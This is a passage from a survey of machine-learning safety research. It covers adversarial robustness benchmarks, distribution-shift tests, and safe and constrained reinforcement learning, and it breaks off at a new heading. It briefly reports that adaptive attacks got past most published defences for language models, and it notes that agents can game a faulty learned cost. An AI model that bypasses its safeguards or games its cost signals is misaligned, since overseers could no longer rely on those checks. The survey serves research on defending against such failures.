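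AutoAttack's four attacks are fixed, so someone could build a defence that happens to withstand them but not others. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had insisted that anyone proposing a defence must also design attacks specifically against it. Croce and Hein replied that even papers trying to follow this advice had got their evaluations wrong. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which researchers could add others. AutoAttack became the standard test for the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020), which had more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

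### Knocking over the stop sign

AutoAttack improved the measurement of robustness inside a norm ball. Two years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had questioned why anyone concerned with security should care about the norm ball. Gilmer then helped organise the first UDL workshop.

Gilmer and colleagues found more than fifty papers using essentially the same rules, often with a stop sign as the example. They pointed out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car must cope with a missing one anyway. Other motivating examples had similar problems. A malware author can use any program that does the damage and has no reason to stay close to an existing one. They looked for a real product or service where the attacker's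 changes had to be undetectable, but found no compelling example.

The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is usually a large change under any of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues showed what an attacker could do without the limit. They took the digit network from Mądry and colleagues, then the best available, and altered only the background of each picture, leaving the digit perfectly readable. The network's accuracy fell to zero. In a second attack, they drew a random line across the picture and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

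In their simplest attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Every defence they reviewed was vulnerable to this, and many left the network more vulnerable than having no defence, because they increased its mistakes on such pictures.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this. He thought security depended less on how many errors a network makes than on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. He also thought some loss of ordinary accuracy could be worth accepting if attackers were common enough. The paper reproduces an example in which one defence was preferable to an undefended network only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

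Goodfellow developed the idea of repeating a mistake further in 2019. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) is probably the fuller version of his talk at Safe Machine Learning, which came two months later. If a network is wrong on 2% of ordinary pictures, an attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can then keep submitting the same picture. About 9,950 of 10,000 attempts would succeed. Limiting the attacker to a 5% success rate over those 10,000 attempts would require an error rate on ordinary pictures of about one in 10,000.

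Neither adversarial training nor certification helps here, since neither removes ordinary mistakes. Answering at random part of the time helps only somewhat, because the attacker can keep using any picture that the network gets wrong more often than right. Goodfellow concluded that a secure model must keep changing after release. He recognised that this makes safety harder to ensure, because developers can test a fixed model before release but cannot yet check in advance that every later update will be sound.

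### Ignoring changes that matter

The objections so far were that the norm ball leaves out most real attacks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) raised a problem inside the ball, where altering an input can change the right answer without changing the network's. An ordinary adversarial example does the reverse, changing the network's answer when the right answer has stayed the same. A program that labels every picture "3" is perfectly robust to ordinary adversarial examples but has no defence against the kind this paper studied.

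Their attack starts with a handwritten digit, such as an 8, and finds the training example of a different digit that looks most similar once rotated, shifted or resized. It then changes the 8 towards that example as little as possible. One version limits the number of pixels changed, and a median of 25 out of 784 was enough. The ℓ∞ version instead lets each pixel change by up to 30% of its range.

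Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. They gave a new label to 55 of 100 digits altered under the first rule and 21 of 100 under the second. On those 55 digits, an undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time, and a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels agreed 38% of the time. On the 21 digits from the second rule, nearly every network, robust or not, kept the old label for all 21.

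I think the 21 digits are the more important result. They show that a ball of a size researchers were using contained pictures whose correct label had changed, so a network that never changes its answer inside that ball must be wrong about some of them. The evidence that robust training makes the problem worse is weaker. It comes mainly from the 55 digits, and one of the robust networks agreed with people slightly more often than the undefended one, at 58%. The undefended network also failed on all 21. A follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), suggested that training on a wider variety of altered examples might reduce both kinds of error.

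### The case for a small formal problem

Defenders of the norm ball conceded much of this. Carlini and colleagues called the threat model "highly limited" and agreed that it did not match real threats well. They argued that a network which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, so robustness to tiny changes is a necessary step. *RobustBench* likewise describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A precise threat model also makes claims of robustness testable.

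They also wanted to assess the risk of rare accidents, which can happen without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. A determined search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence about rare accidents than a run of successful random tests.

This second argument seems stronger to me. The argument from necessity works only if the norm ball is small enough that correct labels never change within it, and for handwritten digits it wasn't. Progress on a necessary condition also may not be progress towards the goal. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two colleagues originally meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Four years later, the best solutions came from training directly on the toy problem,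 and they did not seem to carry over.

The two sides overlapped. Goodfellow co-wrote both the critique and the guidelines, and Carlini and Papernot, who worked on the guidelines, also co-wrote the paper on excessive invariance. Most of the people involved agreed that the norm ball was unrealistic, but they differed over how much more work it deserved.

### Snow, blur and bad compression

Some robustness research dealt with conditions such as fog, which are not designed to exploit a network's weaknesses but will certainly affect camera images. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who both helped to run UDL, built a benchmark for such conditions called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test pictures, from four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as pixelation. Each kind comes in five strengths, which makes 75 versions of every picture. Researchers may train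 on other distortions but are not supposed to train on these, because the benchmark tests how a network copes with something new.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For a corruption c, add up the network's error rates E at the five strengths s and divide by AlexNet's total:

CEc = Σₛ E(network, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

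The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a network's error rates at five levels of fog are 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%, and AlexNet's are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%. The rates total 200 and 250, so the network's corruption error is 200/250, or 80%. The relative corruption error compares how much fog adds to each network's total. If the error rate on clear pictures is 20% for the network and 40% for AlexNet, fog adds 100 points to the network's total and 50 to AlexNet's, so the relative corruption error is 200%. The network has a lower error rate than AlexNet in every condition, but fog raises its error rate more.

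Something like this happened with real networks:

| Network | Error on clean pictures | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures, but its mCE was only 23% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness over those years, and possibly a slight decline. The plain corruption error is the right measure for someone choosing a network for a car, who wants the fewest errors in fog. The relative measure is more useful for judging whether research has made networks less dependent on clear pictures.

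They also tested whether a network's answer stays steady through a sequence of slightly different pictures, such as pictures of an object moving across the frame one pixel at a time. One defence against adversarial examples made answers noticeably steadier even though other researchers had already bypassed it, so a method that failed against attackers could still improve the average case.

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are simulated, and their selection is somewhat arbitrary. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* notes that the benchmark has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotated or partly blocked images. The benchmark was still convenient, and Ovadia and colleagues used a similar set of distortions to test calibration.

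### Paintings and French shops

Two groups at UDL in 2020 reached different conclusions about whether networks that improve on simulated blur also improve on photographs with real blur. The question mattered in practice. In Thailand, for example, health workers had found that a system for detecting diabetic eye disease did worse in clinics than in the laboratory.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected several new image test sets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, so most networks had trained on few such pictures. Another set contains shop fronts from Google StreetView, and it let the researchers change the country, year or camera while keeping the other two fixed.

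| Network or method | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% |

AugMix and DeepAugment both distort training pictures so that the network relies less on fine texture. AugMix combines simple alterations at random, while DeepAugment passes each picture through a second network that the researchers have deliberately perturbed. Together they reduced the error rate on the renditions by more than ten percentage points, though the network still misclassified over half of them.

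The gap between the two columns is a bad measure of success. The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap in the table, at 43.5 points, but the highest error in both columns. Its gap is small mainly because it does badly on ordinary photographs.

Networks trained on shop fronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico had roughly twice the error rate on shop fronts in France, whichever distortions the researchers had used in training. Changing the year or the camera had little effect. Distorting texture seems to help with paintings, where the texture differs, but not with unfamiliar architecture. No method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested helped with every kind of change, and they concluded that no single number could measure robustness.

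### Accuracy beyond the trend

The other group, Rohan Taori, Achal Dave and colleagues, presented *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found that robustness to simulated changes often did not carry over to natural ones. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an early version of this work found that pre-training and better ordinary accuracy helped, but other methods did not.

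Part of the difference came from how Taori and colleagues measured success. More accurate networks usually do better on unfamiliar pictures too, so a method might appear to make a network robust when it has only made it better in general. To separate the two, they plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy on the shifted pictures for many standard networks and fitted a trend. A network's effective robustness is its distance above that trend:

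effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the trend predicts from ordinary accuracy

Suppose networks with 75% ordinary accuracy usually get 63% on the shifted pictures. A new network that gets 75% on ordinary pictures and 68% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of five percentage points. A network that gets 80% and 68% has none if the trend predicts 68% for networks with 80% ordinary accuracy.

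On the renditions in ImageNet-R, ResNet-152 made fewer errors than ResNet-50, but it was also more accurate on ordinary photographs, which may explain some or all of its gain. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points while very slightly lowering ordinary accuracy, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain their gain. Hendrycks and colleagues presented this result as clear evidence that methods for improving robustness can help with natural changes.

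The two findings are compatible. One of Taori and colleagues' main tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The new photographs look much like the old ones, so a method that reduces reliance on texture has little to correct. How much the two sets differ is also uncertain. Accuracy first appeared to fall by 11 to 14 points on the new set, but a later analysis attributed much of the fall to statistical bias in how the set was built and put the corrected figure at 3.6 points.

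A year later, the UDL paper *Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller, Taori and colleagues, examined this trend. It reported a strong correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife camera photographs and a task about the position of objects. The correlation held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. On these shifts, the most reliable way to make a network more robust was to make it more accurate. This later led people to ask whether such benchmarks measured anything besides capability.

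The correlation was weaker for some of the simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. The hospital result matters because medicine was one of the two uses that UDL's organisers kept naming. A hospital that picks the most accurate network on its own slides cannot assume that network will also be the most accurate on slides from other hospitals.

### After the workshops

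Models have become more robust inside the norm ball, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 44% for the network Mądry and colleagues had published seven years earlier. Bartoldson's group also estimated that people would label only about 90% of the altered pictures correctly, because some of the permitted changes had made the original label wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues had found the same problem with handwritten digits, where the permitted changes were much larger.

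By 2025 much of the field had moved on to language models, for which nobody has an equally simple threat model. People can rephrase a request in countless ways, and no norm measures whether two phrasings mean the same thing. The evaluation problem also recurred. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks designed for each defence. The attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for the majority.

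Networks have improved much more on natural changes, mostly because of larger and more varied training data. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It matched an older ResNet's 76% on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's own examples, and it classified 89% of the renditions in ImageNet-R correctly, against 38% for the ResNet. But the internet is full of paintings and cartoons, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), reported that similar models lost much of this advantage when trained on internet photographs without the renditions. CLIP's approach works well for recognising cartoons, but it is less reassuring for anyone who needs a program to cope with kinds of image missing from its training data.

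## What did safety mean in decision-making and reinforcement learning?

A robot's actions, unlike an image classifier's answers, affect what it encounters next, so one mistake can lead to others. A robot that learns by trial and error may also have to do something dangerous to find out that it is dangerous. Researchers at the NeurIPS workshops of 2019 and 2021 therefore judged safety over whole sequences of actions, but they disagreed about what to limit. Some limited average harm, others limited harm in the worst cases, and researchers from control theory preferred to keep the system out of certain situations altogether.

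### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect:

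J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows T can find the best policy by working backwards, because the value of each state depends only on the values of the states that might follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital earns reward only for making deliveries. The quickest route runs through a crowded corridor, so the robot will take it and bump into people. The designer could subtract a penalty for each bump, but would have to guess how large to make it.

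### A limit on average cost

A constrained MDP keeps the bumps separate from the reward. It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d, and the agent must

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is expected total reward and J_c is expected total cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2019 that researchers adopt this as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration. They argued that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL the designer fixes the fine. In constrained RL the designer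 chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

Suppose the hospital robot has two policies. Policy A earns a reward of 10 a day and bumps into four people, while policy B earns 6 and bumps into one. The limit is an average of two bumps a day. If the robot uses A on a fraction p of days, it averages 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p bumps a day, which reaches the limit when p is one third. The best mixture therefore uses A one day in three and earns an average reward of about 7.33 a day.

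An algorithm can find this mixture with a multiplier λ, which sets a price on each unit of cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

When the penalty λ is 1, A is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and B is worth 5, so the robot chooses A and exceeds the limit. When λ is 2, A is worth 2 and B is worth 4, so the robot chooses B and gives up reward unnecessarily. When λ is 4/3, the two are worth the same and the robot can mix them. The algorithm raises λ when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below. A designer using a fixed penalty would almost certainly have ended up with only A or only B.

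The mixture satisfies the limit, but on one day in three the robot bumps into twice as many people as the limit allows. If A's four bumps are an average, some days could be much worse. This may be acceptable for bumps but would not be for fatal drug doses.

### Safety Gym

In November 2019, three weeks before the NeurIPS workshop on decision-making, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing constrained RL. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target, while avoiding whatever the designers have marked as unsafe, such as dangerous patches of floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The robot can be Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising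 a route.

Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels with safety requirements, which makes 18 environments. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, a robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which it did something unsafe, and the limit was an average total of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They tested two standard RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which ignored the costs, and "Lagrangian" versions of both, which used a multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1.

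| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The algorithms with a multiplier roughly kept to the limit, but they earned only a quarter to a third as much reward as PPO. CPO earned much more and broke the limit in nearly every environment. This contradicted an earlier result by Achiam himself, who had introduced CPO with colleagues in 2017. The comparison is fairly rough because the researchers tuned each kind of algorithm by hand and ran each one only three times per environment.

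Doggo, which has four legs, was the hardest robot to train. PPO taught it to walk and earn high rewards when costs did not count. With a multiplier, the algorithms could keep costs low, but PPO earned essentially no reward and TRPO earned about 5% of what ordinary PPO had earned.

The last column of the table matters because a robot can do harm while learning. Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard algorithms that keep no record of past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them. They thought methods with a memory or a model of the environment were more promising. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that builds on Safety Gym, offers a wider range of tests.

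### Limiting the worst cases

One way to rule out the robot's bad days is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose that A always causes exactly four bumps and B exactly one, and that the limit of two now applies to the average over the worst 10% of days. If the robot uses A on a fraction p of days, and p is less than 10%, that average is

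(4p + 1 × (0.1 − p)) / 0.1 = 1 + 30p

It reaches 2 when p is 1/30. The robot can use A on only one day in 30 instead of one in three, and its reward falls from 7.33 to 6.13.

A robust MDP instead deals with the possibility that the designer's model of the world is wrong. The designer specifies an uncertainty set of possible models, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose errors in the robot's model of how people move could lead to up to 50% more bumps than predicted. In the worst case A causes six bumps and B causes 1.5, so the robot can use A one day in nine and earns 6.44. If there could be twice as many bumps as predicted, the robot must always use B. If there could be even more, no mixture satisfies the limit. This is the overcaution that the 2019 organisers complained about.

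In their *Call for Papers*, the organisers also asked for a better understanding of how risk and robustness were related. Two of them, Yinlam Chow and Shie Mannor, had already found one connection in work with Marco Pavone, who spoke at the workshop. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a certain budget. When CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes, the budget lets an imaginary opponent multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten. In the example above, the robot uses A on one day in 30. The opponent can raise this to one in three, which makes the average cost 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, exactly the limit. Guarding against rare bad luck can therefore be the same problem as guarding against a faulty model.

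CVaR is harder to compute than an ordinary average. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the usual method of working backwards fails because the best action no longer depends only on where the robot is. It also depends on how many people the robot has already bumped into, since that affects whether today will be among the worst 10% of days. Adding the cost so far to the state fixes this in principle, but it makes the range of states continuous and requires far more computation. Chow and colleagues offered an approximate method with a limit on its error. Research on combining the two ideas has continued, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) considers uncertainty sets that change with the agent's decisions.

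### Deciding from limited data

Daniel Kuhn's 2019 talk was about how to choose an uncertainty set from data. A shop that has recorded demand on 100 days can work out which order would have been cheapest on those days. But when the sample is small, that order often looks cheapest partly by luck, so its real cost tends to be higher than predicted. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) called the probability that the real cost exceeds the prediction "out-of-sample disappointment". They looked for the least pessimistic way to predict costs that still makes this probability shrink exponentially with the number of observations N, roughly like e^(−rN) for a chosen rate r.

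They proved that a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is best by this standard. It picks the decision x with the lowest worst-case cost over all distributions P near the observed one, P̂:

min over x, max over P with D(P̂ ‖ P) ≤ r, of the expected cost of x under P

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how different two distributions are. DRO has the same form as adversarial training, except that the inner step in adversarial training finds the most damaging picture instead of the most damaging distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes deep connections between the two.

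Because P̂ comes before P in D, the set includes distributions that give some probability to events missing from the data. If the shop has never recorded a flood and r is 0.05, the set includes distributions in which the chance of a flood is as high as 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. Most earlier work had used the reverse order, which gives an event missing from the data a probability of zero in every distribution considered.

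The theorem covers a narrower problem than a robot faces. It applies to a single decision and assumes that the data are independent samples from the same distribution that will determine the real cost. It also assumes a finite list of scenarios, so the shop's planner can allow for a flood when none has happened before only if somebody put floods on the list.

### Penalising uncertainty

At the 2021 workshop, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues from the universities of Pennsylvania and Melbourne presented a method for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan inside it. Such an agent can test a dangerous plan in simulation, but the model may wrongly predict that the plan is safe. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made the agent add a penalty to its predicted costs wherever the model was uncertain:

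expected total of [ c(s, a) + κ u(s, a) ] ≤ limit

Here u measures the model's uncertainty and κ sets how cautious the agent should be. Training repeats four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data collected so far.
2. Inside the model, find the policy with the highest reward whose predicted cost, including the penalty, stays under the limit.
3. Run that policy in the real environment and record the actual cost.
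4. Raise κ if the actual cost was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below.

For environments with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty keeps every policy used during training under the limit, with a probability the designer chooses. The penalty depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. It is usually too large to be practical, and sometimes no policy can meet the limit once it is added. Using an adjustable κ instead makes the method usable but loses the guarantee.

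In 100 small simulated grids, the agent never exceeded the limit during training and earned nearly as much as the best possible policy. A running robot exceeded its speed limit in an average of 1.7 out of 100 training episodes. PPO with a multiplier reached a similar reward, but it took 1,000 episodes and exceeded the limit in 108 of them. The method did much worse in a racing game where the agent saw only images and any skid counted as a violation. It exceeded the limit in 93 of 200 episodes, compared with 101 for PPO with a multiplier, which hardly learned to drive. An agent that starts with no information about skidding will probably have to skid a few times, and this rule raises κ only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

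### Reachability and safety filters

Control researchers often want to keep a system out of certain states altogether. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. If the car is 20 metres from a wall, a collision is already unavoidable. Reachability analysis starts from the collisions and works backwards to find every state that makes one unavoidable. If there is another driver on the road, a state counts as unsafe when that driver could cause a collision whatever the car did.

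A safety filter uses this set of states to check the decisions of another program, the planner, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands. While the car is far from the unsafe states, the filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged. When the car gets close to them, the filter replaces the planner's command with a similar one that keeps the car safe.

Pavone's 2019 talk described a filter of this kind, which his group had tested on a full-sized car. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) reports experiments in which the robot car had to change lanes past a car whose human driver swerved into its path. With the filter, the robot car avoided the other car and completed the manoeuvre fairly smoothly. A simpler controller, which switched from the planner to emergency avoidance, made it swerve more violently off the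 road.

The guarantee depends on what the designers assume other drivers can do. If any nearby car might make the most dangerous manoeuvre possible at any moment, a car in heavy traffic may have no safe states. The 2018 paper acknowledges that absolute safety on a crowded road may be unrealistic. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks* (2020), a later version, leaves pedestrians, cyclists and encounters between more than two vehicles to future work.

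Two papers at the 2021 workshop used a related tool called a barrier function. This function of the state is positive wherever the system is safe, and the controller allows only actions that keep it positive. One paper was about cars merging into traffic, and the other dealt with uncertainty about how the system moves.

### Testing a policy without using it

A hospital replacing its treatment policy may care less about limits on cost than about whether the new policy is worse than the current one. It can check this by off-policy evaluation. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the records of patients whose treatment under the old policy resembles what the new policy would have chosen. If the old policy picked a treatment half the time and the new one would pick it 90% of the time, each such decision multiplies the patient's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

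The weights become extreme when treatment involves many decisions. After ten decisions that all match the new policy's preference, a patient's weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Only about one patient in 1,000 will have such a record, so the estimate can depend on what happened to a few patients. Kallus and Uehara studied this "curse of horizon" in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019). They proved that when the rules of the process can change over time, evaluation over an unlimited horizon is feasible only if the two policies are similar enough. Nathan Kallus spoke about the problem at the workshop that December.

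Estimates can be more accurate in an ordinary MDP whose rules stay the same. How an agent reached a state doesn't affect what happens next, so an evaluator can compare how often the two policies visit each state and ignore the rest of the history. Every step then provides useful information, so with N records of T steps each, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT) instead of 1/N, and one very long record can be enough. Kallus and Uehara gave a method that reaches this limit under certain conditions. Medical records probably fit the assumptions poorly, because they often leave out facts that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery.

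An estimate of a new policy's value is not enough to make switching to it safe. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) defines high-confidence off-policy evaluation as finding a lower bound on a policy's value that is correct with a chosen probability. The usual rule, described in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), is to pick the policy with the highest lower bound, or keep the present policy if no bound exceeds its value. Suppose the present policy scores 50. One candidate has an estimated score of 60 with a standard error of 8, and another has 56 with a standard error of 2. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives 95% lower bounds of about 47 and 53. The second candidate is the one to choose, despite its lower estimate, because only its bound is above 50.

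The calculation above assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which may be false when a few patients have very large weights. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that, for this reason, researchers call policies that pass a similar test "semi-safe".

### The 2021 programme

By 2021, most of these approaches appeared on the programme of the NeurIPS workshop on safe and robust control, which met online on 13 December. Mannor was one of six invited speakers, and he gave a talk called *A Retrospective of robust RL* at that year's conference. The others were Ye Pu, Aleksandra Faust, Angelique Taylor, Ugo Rosolia and Rohin Shah. The accepted papers covered attacks on RL agents, voltage control in power grids and steering unmanned boats, among other subjects. The organisers gave the best paper award to Yanchao Sun and colleagues for a method of finding the most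 damaging attack on an RL agent.

The panelists had quite different ideas of safety. They included Mannor and Marek Petrik, who worked on robust MDPs; Claire Tomlin, a control theorist known for reachability analysis; and Hadfield-Menell, from alignment research (NeurIPS, *Safe RL Panel Discussion*, 2021).

In the afternoon, Animesh Garg and Emma Brunskill debated Hadfield-Menell and Faust for an hour. NeurIPS's *Safe RL Debate* (2021) also lists Sylvia Herbert, one of the organisers, who presumably chaired it. Neither that page nor the workshop's site gives the motion, so it is unclear what the two sides disagreed about.

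### Who writes down the cost?

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody must specify what is unsafe. Constrained MDPs need a cost function, reachability analysis needs a set of forbidden states, and off-policy evaluation needs a way to score outcomes. A hospital robot that stays within its limit on bumps can still block a fire exit if nobody specified that as unsafe. Ray and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that constrained RL was "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

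In Safety Gym, the designers decide which events count as unsafe. The easier version of its navigation task has one vase, which the robot can hit without penalty, while the harder version counts hitting a vase as unsafe, although the vase is no more fragile. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the vase stood for something the designer had forgotten to mention. A benchmark that lists every unsafe event in advance leaves out that part of the problem. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) makes a similar distinction between safe exploration, where failure is clearly defined, and side effects, which are hard to measure in general.

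One way to limit side effects is to penalize an agent for changing its surroundings, an approach Amodei and colleagues discussed in 2016. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes this penalty as a rough approximation of the harms that designers didn't specify. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a big change is more likely to do harm than good. But the approximation is poor when the task requires a big change, such as clearing a building site.

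Another reply is to learn the costs from people. Ray and colleagues argued that methods for learning a reward from human data could also learn a cost function, and that keeping the two separate might help. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product may have no use for what it learned about assembling the first, but it still needs the rule against hitting people.

Several papers at the 2021 workshop explored how an agent could infer rules from people's behaviour, including *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Dimitris Papadimitriou, Usman Anwar and Daniel Brown. The idea is to look for shortcuts that people do not take. If everybody walks around a lawn when crossing it would be quicker, there is probably a rule against walking on the grass. A Bayesian method gives each possible rule a probability according to how well it explains people's behaviour,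 so the agent can stay cautious about rules it is unsure of.

Scott Niekum's 2019 talk was about agents that have to infer the reward as well. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, said that very little work had been done on safety in this setting. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which he co-wrote, extends high-confidence evaluation to it. Given demonstrations D and a demonstrator whose true reward function R* is unknown, the aim is a lower bound ĝ on the policy's performance g such that

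P( g(π, R*) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose a program draws 100 reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, drawing more plausible ones more often. If a policy scores at least 40 under 95 of them, a user can be about 95% confident that its true score is at least 40.

Learning from people answers part of the objection, because nobody has to write a complete list of rules. But the agent can only learn rules that affected the behaviour it saw. If the people it observed never passed a lawn, it can't learn from them whether they would cross one. The 95% in Niekum's setting also depends on the true reward being among those the program can represent. An agent that maximises reward under a learned cost function can gain reward by finding places where that function underestimates the cost, which is the same problem as gaming a faulty reward.

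### Constraints in newer systems

Researchers have since used constrained RL to train language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked people to compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one model to predict helpfulness, which served as the reward, and another to predict harm, the cost. A multiplier balanced the two during training, much as in Safety Gym. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Borong Zhang and colleagues applied a constrained MDP to models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements.

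The limit in *Safe RLHF* applies to the average predicted harm over many prompts, so a model could satisfy it while giving a few very dangerous answers if enough of the others were harmless. The hospital robot's limit on bumps has the same weakness.

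## How did alignment research appear in these workshops?

Krakovna counted five papers on long-term safety at ICLR's 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. Four were on reinforcement learning (RL) and used news feeds, pinball, surgery and lava as examples, rather than superintelligence. In the fifth, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private companies supervised by the government.

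Each of the four RL papers was about what happens when an assumption common at ICLR is false, such as the assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Agents that make their own task easier

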